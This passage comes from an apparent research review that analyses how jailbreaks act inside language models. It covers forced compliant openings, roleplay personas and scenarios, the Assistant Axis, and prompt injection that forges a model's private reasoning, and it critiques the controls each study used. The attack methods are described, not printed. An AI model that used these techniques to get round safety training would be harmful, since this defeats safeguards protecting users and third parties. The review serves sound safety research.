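If a small set of changes restores refusal on one prompt, those changes are sufficient on that prompt. This doesn't establish how much of a jailbreak's effect a mediator accounts for on average, or that the model has six separate mechanisms.

Suppose a model refuses when ten features sum to more than 5. The plain request sets each feature to 1, and the jailbreak lowers all ten to 0. Restoring any of the 210 possible sets of six features brings back refusal, but restoring one feature alone does not. A single change along a direction that combines all ten features equally would restore the whole sum. So even if it takes six sparse-autoencoder features to bring back refusal, there could still be a single mediator, with each feature representing part of it.

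LOCA also chooses its changes by their estimated effect on the same prompt it then explains. With thousands of features to choose from at every token, it could restore refusal by changing features that the jailbreak hadn't used to prevent it. And because it takes the best available change at each step, it may miss a smaller set of changes that would also restore refusal.

To show that a set of features mediates jailbreaks on average, one would have to find a fixed set on some prompts and test whether restoring it brings back refusal on held-out prompts. If different jailbreaks needed different features, LOCA could restore refusal on every prompt while any fixed set restored it on only a few. Kumar and Ahuja report how many changes each prompt needed and where those changes were, but not how often the same features recurred. Their results therefore don't settle whether different jailbreaks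 change different features, which is the possibility that motivated LOCA.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing measurements of the model's states with changes to them:

| Study | Reading under a jailbreak | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | harmfulness and refusal scores | steering, on requests without a jailbreak |
| Chua and colleagues | positions on harmfulness and refusal directions | fine-tuning that links the two directions |
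| Ball and colleagues | drop in harmfulness | subtracting jailbreak vectors |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | contribution of the suffix to attention | blocking, weakening and copying attention |
| Kumar and Ahuja | descriptions of the features changed | restoring features on single prompts |

The claim that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness representation intact is based on measurements of the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments help to show what the two directions represent, but they don't show which one a given attack works through. The claim that different jailbreaks share a mechanism is based on an intervention, but that intervention can succeed even when the attacks work in different ways.

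Even the measurements conflict less than they seem to. Ball and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks lowered harmfulness relative to the plain request, while Zhao and colleagues checked whether the request still looked more harmful than harmless. If positive scores mean harmful, a jailbreak that lowered a score from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce harmfulness considerably, but the request would still register as harmful.

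The two groups may also have measured different things. Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, and they list Ball and colleagues' work among studies that used that token. If that is right, some of what Ball and colleagues call harmfulness would be refusal. Ball and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the tokens. They reached similar conclusions, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

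Jailbreaks could well differ early in the computation and converge later. An optimised suffix could draw attention away from the instruction, while a persuasive rewrite could make the instruction seem harmless. Both could then weaken the same internal control over refusal. That convergence would be informative only if it happened in a small part of the model, well before the output.

A direct test would run several attacks on one model and restore harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template to the values they have when the request is made without an attack. It would restore each separately and then both together. If an optimised suffix suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact, restoring refusal should make the model refuse again, while restoring harmfulness should do little. If an attack makes the request seem harmless, restoring harmfulness should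 also bring back refusal. If all the attacks act through one later control, restoring that control should work against all of them.

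## How much of one jailbreak does a single direction undo once controls are applied?

If adding a direction restores refusal under a jailbreak, an unrelated change to the model might have done the same. Ball and colleagues found that even random vectors stopped some attacks. Kwon checks for this repeatedly in a July 2026 preprint on the forced opening, and several of the preprint's most striking results shrank or disappeared under those checks.

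Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 harmful requests. In this setup, the attack cut the refusal rate from 100% to 3%, a total effect of 97 percentage points.

### Why the prompt's harm reading stays the same

The forced words in this attack come after the prompt, so they cannot change the model's states at the end of the prompt. A probe on those states still classified the requests as harmful, as it would without the attack. Kwon therefore reports one AUC per model for separating harmful from benign requests (at least 0.990 in four models) and no separate figure for the attack.

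By construction, those states therefore carry none of the effect, and a complete cut carries all of it.

In each of the four models, the answered requests had an average probe score between 0.907 and 0.981. The average would have been low if the attack had worked only on requests that the probe scored as mild. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered almost every request, though, so its average could hardly have shown such a pattern.

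To undo the attack, Kwon therefore had to intervene on the reply, where the forced words do change the model's states.

### A benign state restores refusal too

Kwon replaced the state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful requests. Refusal returned to 97–100% at each of four layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to 100% in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. This looks like strong evidence that the attack works by removing a harm signal from the reply.

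But the average state for benign requests restored just as much refusal at every layer in both models. If the harm signal in the copied state had been responsible, a benign state should have left the model complying. Kwon calls this generic disruption. Replacing the state disrupts whatever the forced words had set up, and the model goes back to refusing because the prompt still contains a harmful request.

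The benign control rules out the claim that refusal returned because the new state represented harm. But the replaced state could still have been important. It may well have carried the influence of the agreeable opening, in which case overwriting it with almost anything would help.

Disrupting the model can also make refusal disappear. Switching off any one of its 336 attention heads left refusal at 100%. Switching off the whole first attention layer reduced it to zero by string match, but Kwon read the replies and found gibberish. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering along unrelated directions can weaken refusal as well, so experimenters need random directions for comparison whether they are trying to strengthen refusal or weaken it.

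### The harm direction against random directions

Kwon next added only the direction that the probe uses to detect harm, and compared it with random directions of the same length, perpendicular to it. The table shows two cells (combinations of settings such as layer and strength) and a repeat of one on a held-out split. At strength 1, the added vector is about as long as a typical state at that layer. Each test used 100 harmful requests, and the ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

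| | Layer 12, strength 1 | Layer 8, strength 1.5 | Layer 12, held-out split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the harm direction | 48% (38–58) | 33% (24–42) | 42% (32–52) |
| Average refusal with random directions | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Difference in points | 34 (22–46) | 17 (6–28) | 29 (16–41) |
| Number of random directions | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Benign requests refused, harm direction | 12% | 0% | 15% |
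| Benign requests refused, random directions | 3% | 4% | not given |

The harm direction restored more refusal than the average random direction in all three tests, and the intervals for the difference exclude zero. An earlier attempt with only 15 requests was too small to show this. For the held-out split, Kwon found the direction using one set of requests and tested it on others, so the result isn't specific to the prompts that produced it. The layer and strength still came from an earlier search over several settings.

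On average, random directions restored between a third and a half as much refusal as the harm direction did, and some restored more than it did. At layer 8, the harm direction restored 33%, while four random directions restored between 35% and 60%. If the harm direction were just another random draw, it would do at least this well about one time in five. At layer 12, the harm direction restored 48% and the best random direction restored 60%.

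The intervals concern only the average random direction. Beating that average shows that the harm direction is better than an arbitrary choice, but not that the effect is specific to harm. To show that, the harm direction should also beat nearly all the random directions.

### How demanding a random control is

Random directions have much less effect in some other experiments. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction that makes models decline to answer, and reports no clear systematic change from random directions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), none of three random directions changed refusal when the added vectors were shorter than the model's states, but one partly broke refusal down when the vectors were longer. Kwon's vectors were as long as a typical state or longer, which may be why the random ones had such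 a large effect.

Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, though. A long step along a direction that later layers ignore does nothing, whereas a short step along a sensitive one can change the output a lot. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its effect on the model's preference between two answers was 4.23, which they compared with three kinds of random direction, 320 of each:

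| Comparison directions | 95% had an effect below | Number exceeding 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the eight dimensions where states vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples with randomly reversed labels | 4.12 | 4 |

The controls get stricter further down the table. In a space with thousands of dimensions, fully random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the real one. They may also point mostly into parts of the space that the model hardly uses. Reversing the labels at random keeps the same kind of material but mixes up which example in each pair counts as sycophantic.

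A quarter of the directions that last control produced had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that exceeded 4.23 all had cosines above 0.80. Those four may have worked because they were nearly the same as the real direction. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines along with the result, so that readers can see what a control removes and leaves in.

Steering directions can outperform all three kinds of control on average. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a mean gain of 0.124 from directions for various behaviours, while gains stayed near zero for control directions that were matched for length, built from shuffled labels, or matched for disturbance on unrelated prompts. Kwon's control directions were matched only for length and were perpendicular to the harm direction by design. This is the least demanding of these comparisons, so the 34-point difference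 could shrink under a stricter one.

### Where in the reply the direction works

An early version of Kwon's experiment suggested that the harm direction had to be added throughout the reply, but the comparison changed both where the direction was added and the total amount added. The whole-reply test also added it to the forced words, which the half-reply tests left out.

The corrected version uses one window of 22 tokens, made up of the forced opening and the 18 tokens the model writes next, and varies position and strength separately:

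| Where the direction was added | Strength at each token | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other token | 1 | 1% |
| Every other token | 2 | 48% |

Adding the direction to the second half of the window at double strength gives the same total as adding it to the whole window at strength 1, yet it restores almost nothing. Adding it to the first half at strength 1 gives the same total as adding it to the whole window at half strength, but the results are 42% and 0%, respectively. The total amount therefore can't explain the pattern, and the direction has to be both strong enough and added early.

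In a further check, Kwon skipped the forced words and added the direction only to tokens the model had written. Refusal returned on at most 3% of requests, compared with 57% in the same run when the forced words were included. The direction apparently works by changing how the model represents the words the attacker supplied.

The result also depends on the wording of the forced opening. The harm direction restored 86% of refusals after a very short opening, but only 6% to 12% at the same strength after a longer one that committed the model more firmly to answering. These figures come from a smaller test of 50 requests, but they vary too much for any single percentage to describe forced openings in general.

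Adding the direction to both the prompt and the reply, rather than the reply alone, raised refusal of harmful requests from 48% to 58%, but it also raised refusal of benign requests from 12% to 40%. Changing the states of a benign prompt probably makes the model treat the request as harmful. Adding the direction only to the reply leaves the prompt's states unchanged, so the model can still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

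### A vector taken from the model's own refusals

The harm direction comes from comparing harmful requests with benign ones. Kwon also compared the model's replies to the same kind of request with and without the attack. On 260 harmful requests, Kwon averaged the states over the early part of the reply in both conditions and took the difference:

transplanted vector = average state while refusing − average state while complying

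Adding this vector to the first half of the reply restored refusal on 74% of 100 held-out requests, up from about 0%. Adding it to the whole reply restored refusal on 78%, and adding it to only the first token restored it on 13%. A random vector of the same length did not restore refusal on any request. In Phi-3-mini, the vector restored refusal on 69% of requests and a random one on 2%.

The random control shows that the effect doesn't come from just any vector of that length, and the held-out requests show that the vector works beyond the prompts it came from. Kwon also tested benign requests under the attack, and refusal rose only from 12% to 18%, so the vector doesn't make the model refuse everything.

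This vector is geometrically a single direction, because the experiment adds the same vector to every state in the window, though Kwon treats it as a full state and contrasts it with the single harm direction. One direction can therefore undo about three quarters of this attack. The harm direction undoes less, but the comparison isn't exact, because Kwon matched each vector to random vectors of the same length but didn't match the two vectors to each other.

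It is less clear what the transplanted vector represents. When the model refuses, the early tokens of its reply are already refusal text, so their states partly represent a refusal in progress. Adding that to another reply could make the model continue as if it had begun to refuse. This would stop the attack, but because it would work by imitating the refusal itself, it would explain little about what made the model start complying. A random vector can't test for this, because it contains no trace of refusal text. A better control would be a vector from replies forced to open with a refusal, including replies to benign requests.

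A third direction did much worse, restoring at most 7% of refusals at layer 12 and none at layer 27. Kwon computed it from the difference between the 41 requests that the model refused under the weakened opening and the 29 that it answered. All of these requests were harmful and had the same opening, so the direction should reflect the decision to refuse. The groups were small, so the direction may have been poorly estimated, but it may also be another one that predicts refusal without controlling it.

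### Cutting attention to the forced words

Besides steering, Kwon tried stopping the early tokens of the reply from attending to the forced words. This can't affect the first token the model writes, because that token is computed from the state of the last forced word, so the experiment tests how the attack continues after it has begun.

Removing attention to any part of the text might cause damage, so as a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt, chosen separately for each request. The amount had to match because some tokens, such as the first, receive far more attention than the forced words.

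| Attention removed | Refusal | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the forced words, early in the reply | 24% | 18% |
| To other prompt tokens, same amount | 1% | 50% |
| To the forced words, late in the reply | 4% | 53% |
| To the forced words, throughout the reply | 29% | 3% |

The early cut and one run of its matched control differed by 21 points (interval 12 to 30), which rules out general damage from lost attention as the explanation. Refusal of benign requests rose only from 0% to 4%. But the model still didn't refuse 76% of the harmful requests, so direct attention to the forced words accounts for only part of the attack's effect on refusal.

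The intervention reduced harmful content much more than it increased refusal. With attention cut throughout the reply, about two thirds of replies were neither harmful nor refusals by these measures.

It is therefore unclear whether the forced opening suppresses a safety mechanism at all. Kwon ran the same test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, from before its safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 68% to 30%, and to 66% with the control. Base models therefore depend on the forced words much as safety-trained models do. Kwon concludes that the words keep the reply going mainly because language models continue text the way it began.

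Independent evidence suggests that openings can have this effect without chat training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one opening and 0.2% with another that had the same word but different spacing before it.

One weakness of the base-model control is that base models can also refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, though a comment on it points out that developers had not trained two of the model families on unfiltered web text. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found that one Qwen base model refused 97.5% of harmful requests, while base models from the Llama and Ministral families refused 47.5% and 29.5%.

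Kwon's own measurements partly answer this. Cutting attention to the forced words shifts probability from continued compliance to other words. In the safety-trained model, 24% of the shifted probability went to words that typically open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. The base model therefore stopped producing harmful content without moving much towards refusal. The safety-trained model seems to have something extra that favours refusal, but it is a small part of what the cut changes.

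In a similar check, Kwon found that the feed-forward layers help the reply continue, with little sign that they hold back refusal. Adding the average difference between plain and attacked runs to these layers' outputs had restored refusal on 47% of requests in the safety-trained model, which suggested that the layers contained a safety mechanism. Kwon then changed only the part of their input that came from attention to the forced words, and held everything else fixed. This lowered the probability of complying by 21 percentage points in the safety-trained model and 25 in the base model, but raised the probability of refusal words by only about a quarter of a point in the safety-trained model.

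### What the remaining third means

Dividing the harm direction's advantage over random directions by the total effect gives a rough share:

34 / 97 = 35%

The interval for the 34 points corresponds to shares of 23% to 47%. The same calculation gives 30% on the held-out split and 18% in the layer 8 cell. The layer 12 figure would be (48 − 3) / 97, or 46%, if the effect of the random directions were not subtracted.

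The figure of about a third reflects a convention for discounting generic disruption and is not a natural indirect effect (NIE). Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate the NIE from the mediator's value on the plain request, without a random direction, whereas Kwon compares two steered runs. Kwon's result depends heavily on steering strength. Halving the strength reduced restoration to zero, and raising it from 1 to 1.5 at layer 12 increased restoration to 74%, though refusal of benign requests also rose to 28%.

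Subtracting the random result also assumes that generic disruption and the harm direction's specific effect add up. Suppose the harm direction restores refusal on 48 of 100 requests, and disruption alone would have restored it on 14 of those. The specific effect alone might have been enough on only the other 34, or on all 48. Subtraction gives 34 in both cases. If the specific effect worked only in combination with disruption, even 34 would overstate what it does alone.

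A true restoration test would be hard to design here. The harm direction has its effect at the forced words, but the plain run doesn't contain those words, so there is no plain-request value to copy. The model's own reply has different words in those positions, and their states depend on what they mean. Kwon found that forcing a harmless, unrelated opening moved the state further away from harm along the harm direction than the attack did. A low position there can therefore reflect the topic of the opening words rather than any suppression of harm.

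The transplanted vector is closer to a restoration test, because it moves the average state under attack towards the average state during a refusal. Adding it undoes about 74% of the jailbreak's effect, with no control effect to subtract. But it uses an average instead of each request's own value, and those averages come from text in which the refusal has already begun. A single direction can therefore undo about a third or about three quarters of the same attack's effect, depending on which direction the experimenter adds.

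### How far the numbers extend

The main experiments use two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study has 14 billion. The safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B already behaved differently, still refusing 24% of requests under the attack. Cutting attention to the forced words left refusal at 20% but reduced harmful content from 16% to 0%, compared with 23% under the matched control. Measuring only refusal would have missed this reduction.

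The figures for the harm direction also come from runs in which the model always chose its most probable next token. When Kwon let it sample less probable tokens too, as chat services usually do, the attack remained just as strong, but the harm direction undid it on 21% of 40 requests, down from 50%.

Kwon measured refusal by string match, which can miss refusals in unusual wording. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of refusal phrases with human judgments of 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals. If steering changes how the model phrases its refusals, string matching could bias the comparison between directions.

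The study is also a single-author preprint. In its favour, Kwon set the predictions for the attention test in advance and published a list of every control, including the roughly one third that the original claim failed.

Kwon's reading of the replies suggests that string matching makes the harm direction look weaker than it is. At layer 12, when the direction turned replies away from harmful content without producing a stock refusal, most of them were harmless deflections, such as a supposed guide with no real information. The direction's share of the effect on harmful compliance could therefore be larger than its share of the effect on refusal. Calculating that share would require counting harmful content under the random directions as well, since they may also produce deflections.

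## Do persona and role representations account for roleplay jailbreaks?

A forced opening leaves the prompt unchanged, so Kwon could look for its effect only in the reply. A roleplay jailbreak adds text around the request, which can change the model's states well before the reply begins. One proposal is that the jailbreak weakens the model's distinction between harmful and benign requests where the reply starts. Another is that it moves the model away from its usual assistant character.

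### Where the contrast weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four roleplay prompts, set in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. They tested the prompts on four open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. On plain requests, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% depending on the model and benchmark. Under roleplay, they averaged between 0% and 10.4%.

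For each harmful request, they also wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Subtracting the average state for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a contrast that leaves out much of what the two have in common, including the roleplay text. They then scored how much of the plain contrast survives under roleplay:

score = (roleplay contrast · plain contrast) / (length of plain contrast)²

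A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction. Suppose the plain contrast is (2, 0) and the roleplay contrast is (0.4, 1). The roleplay contrast is still about half as long as the plain one, but the score is only 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 because most of the roleplay contrast now points in a different direction.

They calculated one score over the tokens of the request and another over the tokens that introduce the reply. These are the ranges for three models on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

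| | Request | Start of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The contrast persists at the request but mostly disappears where the reply begins, and it is weakest there when the roleplay succeeds. This fits evidence that some jailbreaks lower refusal readings but leave harmfulness readings high.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that part of the pattern follows from how the models work. Each token draws only on earlier ones, so text placed after the request can change the states at the start of the reply but not those at the request. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also contained a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

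A large drop in the score at the start of the reply also does not always make the model answer, since roleplay had removed about 70% of the contrast there even when the model went on refusing. The further drop in the successful cases may make the model answer, or it may accompany some other change that does.

### From exploratory sweeps to reserved requests

To test whether these states affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues added the lost part of the contrast back at the start of the reply, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised refusal to 100% under all four roleplay prompts.

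That figure comes from the same requests that defined the direction, and it is the best result of a search that was planned to cover 32 layers and four strengths for Llama on AdvBench. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use these sweeps only to locate promising layers. Even at the best settings, the repair did not always work. In Qwen3-14B, it raised refusal by 99.2 points for the security exercise but by 0.2 for the military briefing. Removing the contrast from plain AdvBench requests lowered that model's refusal by at most 6.4 points, so the model can refuse without the contrast.

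For the later tests, the team used about a quarter of the request pairs to build directions and choose settings, used another quarter to check them, and reserved the rest. The reserved set contained 258 AdvBench pairs, at least 230 of which had appeared in the team's earlier analyses. Those analyses could have influenced where the team looked, so the set was not fully held out, but it does test whether settings fixed beforehand continue to work.

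These tests concern one component of the roleplay at a time: the persona, the scenario or the closing instructions. To undo the scenario, for example, Chowdhury and colleagues took the average state without it, subtracted the average state with it, and added a multiple of the difference to prompts that contained it. The table shows the changes in percentage points when the prompt also had closing instructions but no persona. Each figure averages two roleplay prompts and two layers, steered separately:

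| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

Undoing the closing instructions in the same way raised refusal of harmful requests by 6.9 to 37.5 points. The effects therefore extend to requests other than those used to derive the directions, but their size varies widely between models.

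They also don't measure the share of the scenario's effect that these states mediate, because Chowdhury and colleagues used strengths of 2 to 4. Those strengths push the average state past where it would have been without the scenario, so they could restore more refusal than the scenario had removed through these states.

### The cost on benign requests

In Gemma, steering against the scenario raised refusal of benign requests more than refusal of harmful ones. Refusal of harmful requests had less room to rise, since Gemma already refused some of them, but the steered model no longer distinguished between the two. With the military briefing, steering at one layer raised refusal of benign requests from 1.6% to 100%.

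In Gemma, the added vector works more like a general instruction to refuse than a restoration of the model's recognition of harm. If it had restored that recognition, it should have affected harmful requests much more than benign ones. Random controls guard against generic disruption, but they wouldn't reveal this problem, because a direction can cause far more refusal than a random one and still have nothing to do with harm.

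The Llama average hides two very different results:

| Layer steered in Llama | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +31.2 | +0.8 |
| 13 | +87.2 | +66.3 |

The vector restored more refusal of harmful requests at layer 13 than at layer 12, but at layer 13 the model also refused most benign requests. At layer 12, almost all of the restored refusal was on harmful requests. Undoing the closing instructions was also fairly selective in Llama, raising refusal by 33.1 points on harmful requests and 2.7 on benign ones.

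Poor selectivity doesn't prove that the jailbreak works some other way. A roleplay could succeed by lowering a general tendency to refuse, and raising that tendency on a benign request would then cause a refusal. But the steering uses a vector computed from harmful requests, which gives the benign request a value it never had. A restoration test would instead give each benign request its own value from the prompt without the scenario.

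Chowdhury and colleagues came close to this in a further experiment on Llama, using the security exercise. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those the same heads produced for the request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on the reserved requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), and refusal rose by 62.8 points. Refusal of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points.

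This is much better evidence about how the scenario works, although the replacement was partly guaranteed to do little harm on benign prompts. The copied outputs come from benign prompts that the model was already answering, so they are unlikely to cause refusal. The benign replies were also poor before any intervention. The judge model found useful help in only 14.3% of them and repetition, incoherence or irrelevance in 57.4%, so the experiment can't show that the replacement preserves good answers.

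The size of the effect also depended on which requests they used to measure it. On the 32 requests where they tested combinations of heads, replacing these three reduced harmful compliance by 81.2 points, compared with 56.2 on the reserved set. They had chosen those 32 partly by how the model responded to them. Replacing either of two random groups of heads left harmful compliance unchanged or raised it, while replacing a third, which included one of the selected heads, lowered it by 37.2 points.

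It is unclear what the three heads represent. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts with these two instructions changed the replies as expected, but so did copying them between prompts that worded the instruction to analyse differently. Chowdhury and colleagues also leave open whether the heads act through the contrast that their score measures at the start of the reply.

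### Why the components resist a single percentage

Chowdhury and colleagues ran every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. Averaged over three models, two benchmarks and four roleplay prompts, harmful compliance was 13.9% for the plain request and 80.2% for the complete roleplay, a total effect of 66.3 points. The contribution of each component depends on what is already in the prompt:

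| Component | Added to the plain request | Added to one other component | Added to both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3.7 points (6%) | 24.5–31.2 (37–47%) | 14.4 (22%) |
| Scenario | 5.4 points (8%) | 32.9–39.4 (50–59%) | 29.3 (44%) |
| Closing instructions | 12.5 points (19%) | 33.3–46.5 (50–70%) | 29.7 (45%) |

The three components' effects add up to 33% of the total effect when each is measured alone, and to 111% when each is measured by what it adds to the other two. Both sums are correct. The components do little separately, and once two are present, the third has less left to change.

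Averaging each component's contribution over all six orders in which the three could be added to the prompt makes the figures sum to 100%. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is 23% for the persona, 36% for the scenario and 41% for the closing instructions. But the persona's contribution ranges from 6% to 47% depending on the order, and the average doesn't predict the effect of removing the persona from a particular prompt.

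Across all four models, without a persona, the scenario and closing instructions together raised harmful compliance by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects. With a persona, they raised it by 9.2 points less than the sum. These estimates depend on the judge, which marked about 16% of its labels as uncertain. If all of these labels were wrong in the most unfavourable way, either difference could have the opposite sign.

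The same dependence appears inside the model. In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues copied component outputs in both directions, from the prompt without a given part of the roleplay to the prompt with it, and back. The first is a restoration test and the second a transfer test, with the prompt lacking that one part in place of the plain request. The table gives both effects and the interaction in points of harmful compliance:

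| Output copied | Part of the roleplay tested | Persona present | Restoration | Transfer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, layer 15 | Scenario | no | 56.2 | 20.5 | +35.7 |
| Feed-forward, layer 13 | Scenario | no | 23.3 | 7.0 | +16.3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 13 | Scenario | yes | 5.4 | 26.7 | −21.3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 10 | Closing instructions | no | 33.3 | 10.9 | +22.4 |
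| Feed-forward, layer 10 | Closing instructions | yes | 11.2 | 28.7 | −17.5 |

Without a persona, undoing the change in layer 10 has a large effect, but making that change alone has little. With a persona, undoing the change has little effect and making it alone has a large one, probably because the persona can produce the same result in other ways.

### The Assistant Axis

It might be simpler to describe a persona jailbreak as making the model stop being the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures this. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same questions in 275 roles and as themselves. They averaged the states over each set of replies, then subtracted the mean for the roles from the mean for the model's default character. A high position along this direction means the model is close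 to its usual assistant character.

The jailbreak test used 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful responses to 65.3% to 88.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without a persona. A judge model scored the responses and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Steering towards the assistant end made harmful responses much less common, but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models usually still answered the question, but in a harmless way. For instance, when asked how to disrupt a business that damages the environment, a steered model suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

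Constant steering also pushes on states that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the position drops below a threshold. If h is the state, v the axis scaled to length one and τ the threshold, then

new state = h + (τ − h · v) v, if h · v is below τ

and otherwise the state stays the same. With a threshold of 5, a state at position 3 moves to 5 and a state at position 7 doesn't move. They set the threshold at about the average position of the model's ordinary replies and applied it at every token, across eight layers in Qwen3-32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B.

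This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same measures, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The four tests also don't measure whether the model can still play a harmless character, such as a villain in a story or a historical figure, which is the ability capping seems most likely to damage. Keeping the model near its default character could make it worse at playing others, much as steering against the scenario made Gemma refuse benign requests.

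Holding the axis near its usual value removes about 60% of the harmful responses and leaves about 40%, so the axis has a strong influence on harmful compliance. However, the 60% is not the share of the jailbreak's effect that passes through the axis, because the threshold is the same for every request. Capping several layers at every token can also correct changes that the persona didn't make through this direction.

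In another experiment, they put Qwen3-32B and the other models into a role, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The first reply's position along the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses to the second question, which corresponds to 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. This suggests that distance from the assistant matters less than a single-axis account requires, because the response also depends on which character the model has moved towards.

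### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues extracted the axis in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two separate extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so sampling noise explains only part of the difference. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one.

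The English threshold for activation capping doesn't transfer to other languages either. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state, with no jailbreak, was below the threshold, so capping would alter ordinary replies in those languages but not the average English reply. A measurement of how much capping harms benign replies in English is therefore weak evidence of how much it would harm them in a language such as Swahili.

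Yet these differences in geometry had only a small effect on steering. Yoo and colleagues combined one well-known persona prompt with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along each language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. With strong steering towards the assistant, there was no clear difference between the two axes.

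This resembles the earlier finding that refusal directions with low similarity can work through much of the same mechanism. However, the average over nine languages might hide larger differences in some of them, and no human checked the language model's translations.

### When text reads like the model's own reasoning

"Role" also has a more technical meaning in chat models. It is the source of a stretch of text, which the chat format labels as the system, the user, a tool, the model's private reasoning or its reply. Models learn to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the source largely from how a text reads, even when the label contradicts it, and that attackers can exploit this.

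To measure the inferred source, they placed identical web text under each of the five labels and trained a probe to predict the label from the model's states. On new text, the probe outputs the probability that a token belongs to a particular role, which serves as a role reading.

Their attack adds a passage to the user's message that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that helping is allowed. They tested it on six OpenAI models released in 2025. Without the added passage, these models answered 0% to 4% of the harmful requests. The attack succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the other three.

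The success of a forged passage depended little on its argument and much more on its style. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. When another model rewrote the passages to keep the argument but remove the typical style of the target's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. The probability that the probe assigned to the passage being the target's own reasoning fell from 79% to 29%.

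Ye and colleagues then pooled 626 attempts and sorted them by this reading. The success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. They call this a dose-response relationship and say it supports a causal pathway in which style leads to role confusion, which then causes safety training to fail.

But the 626 attempts combine the original and rewritten versions, which could produce much of the rise. Suppose every original passage had an 85% chance of success and every rewritten one a 10% chance, whatever its reading. Because the originals have higher readings, the lowest group would be mostly rewritten passages and succeed about 10% of the time, while the highest would be mostly originals and succeed about 85%. The curve would climb steeply even though the reading made no difference within either version. Separate curves for the two versions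 would be more informative.

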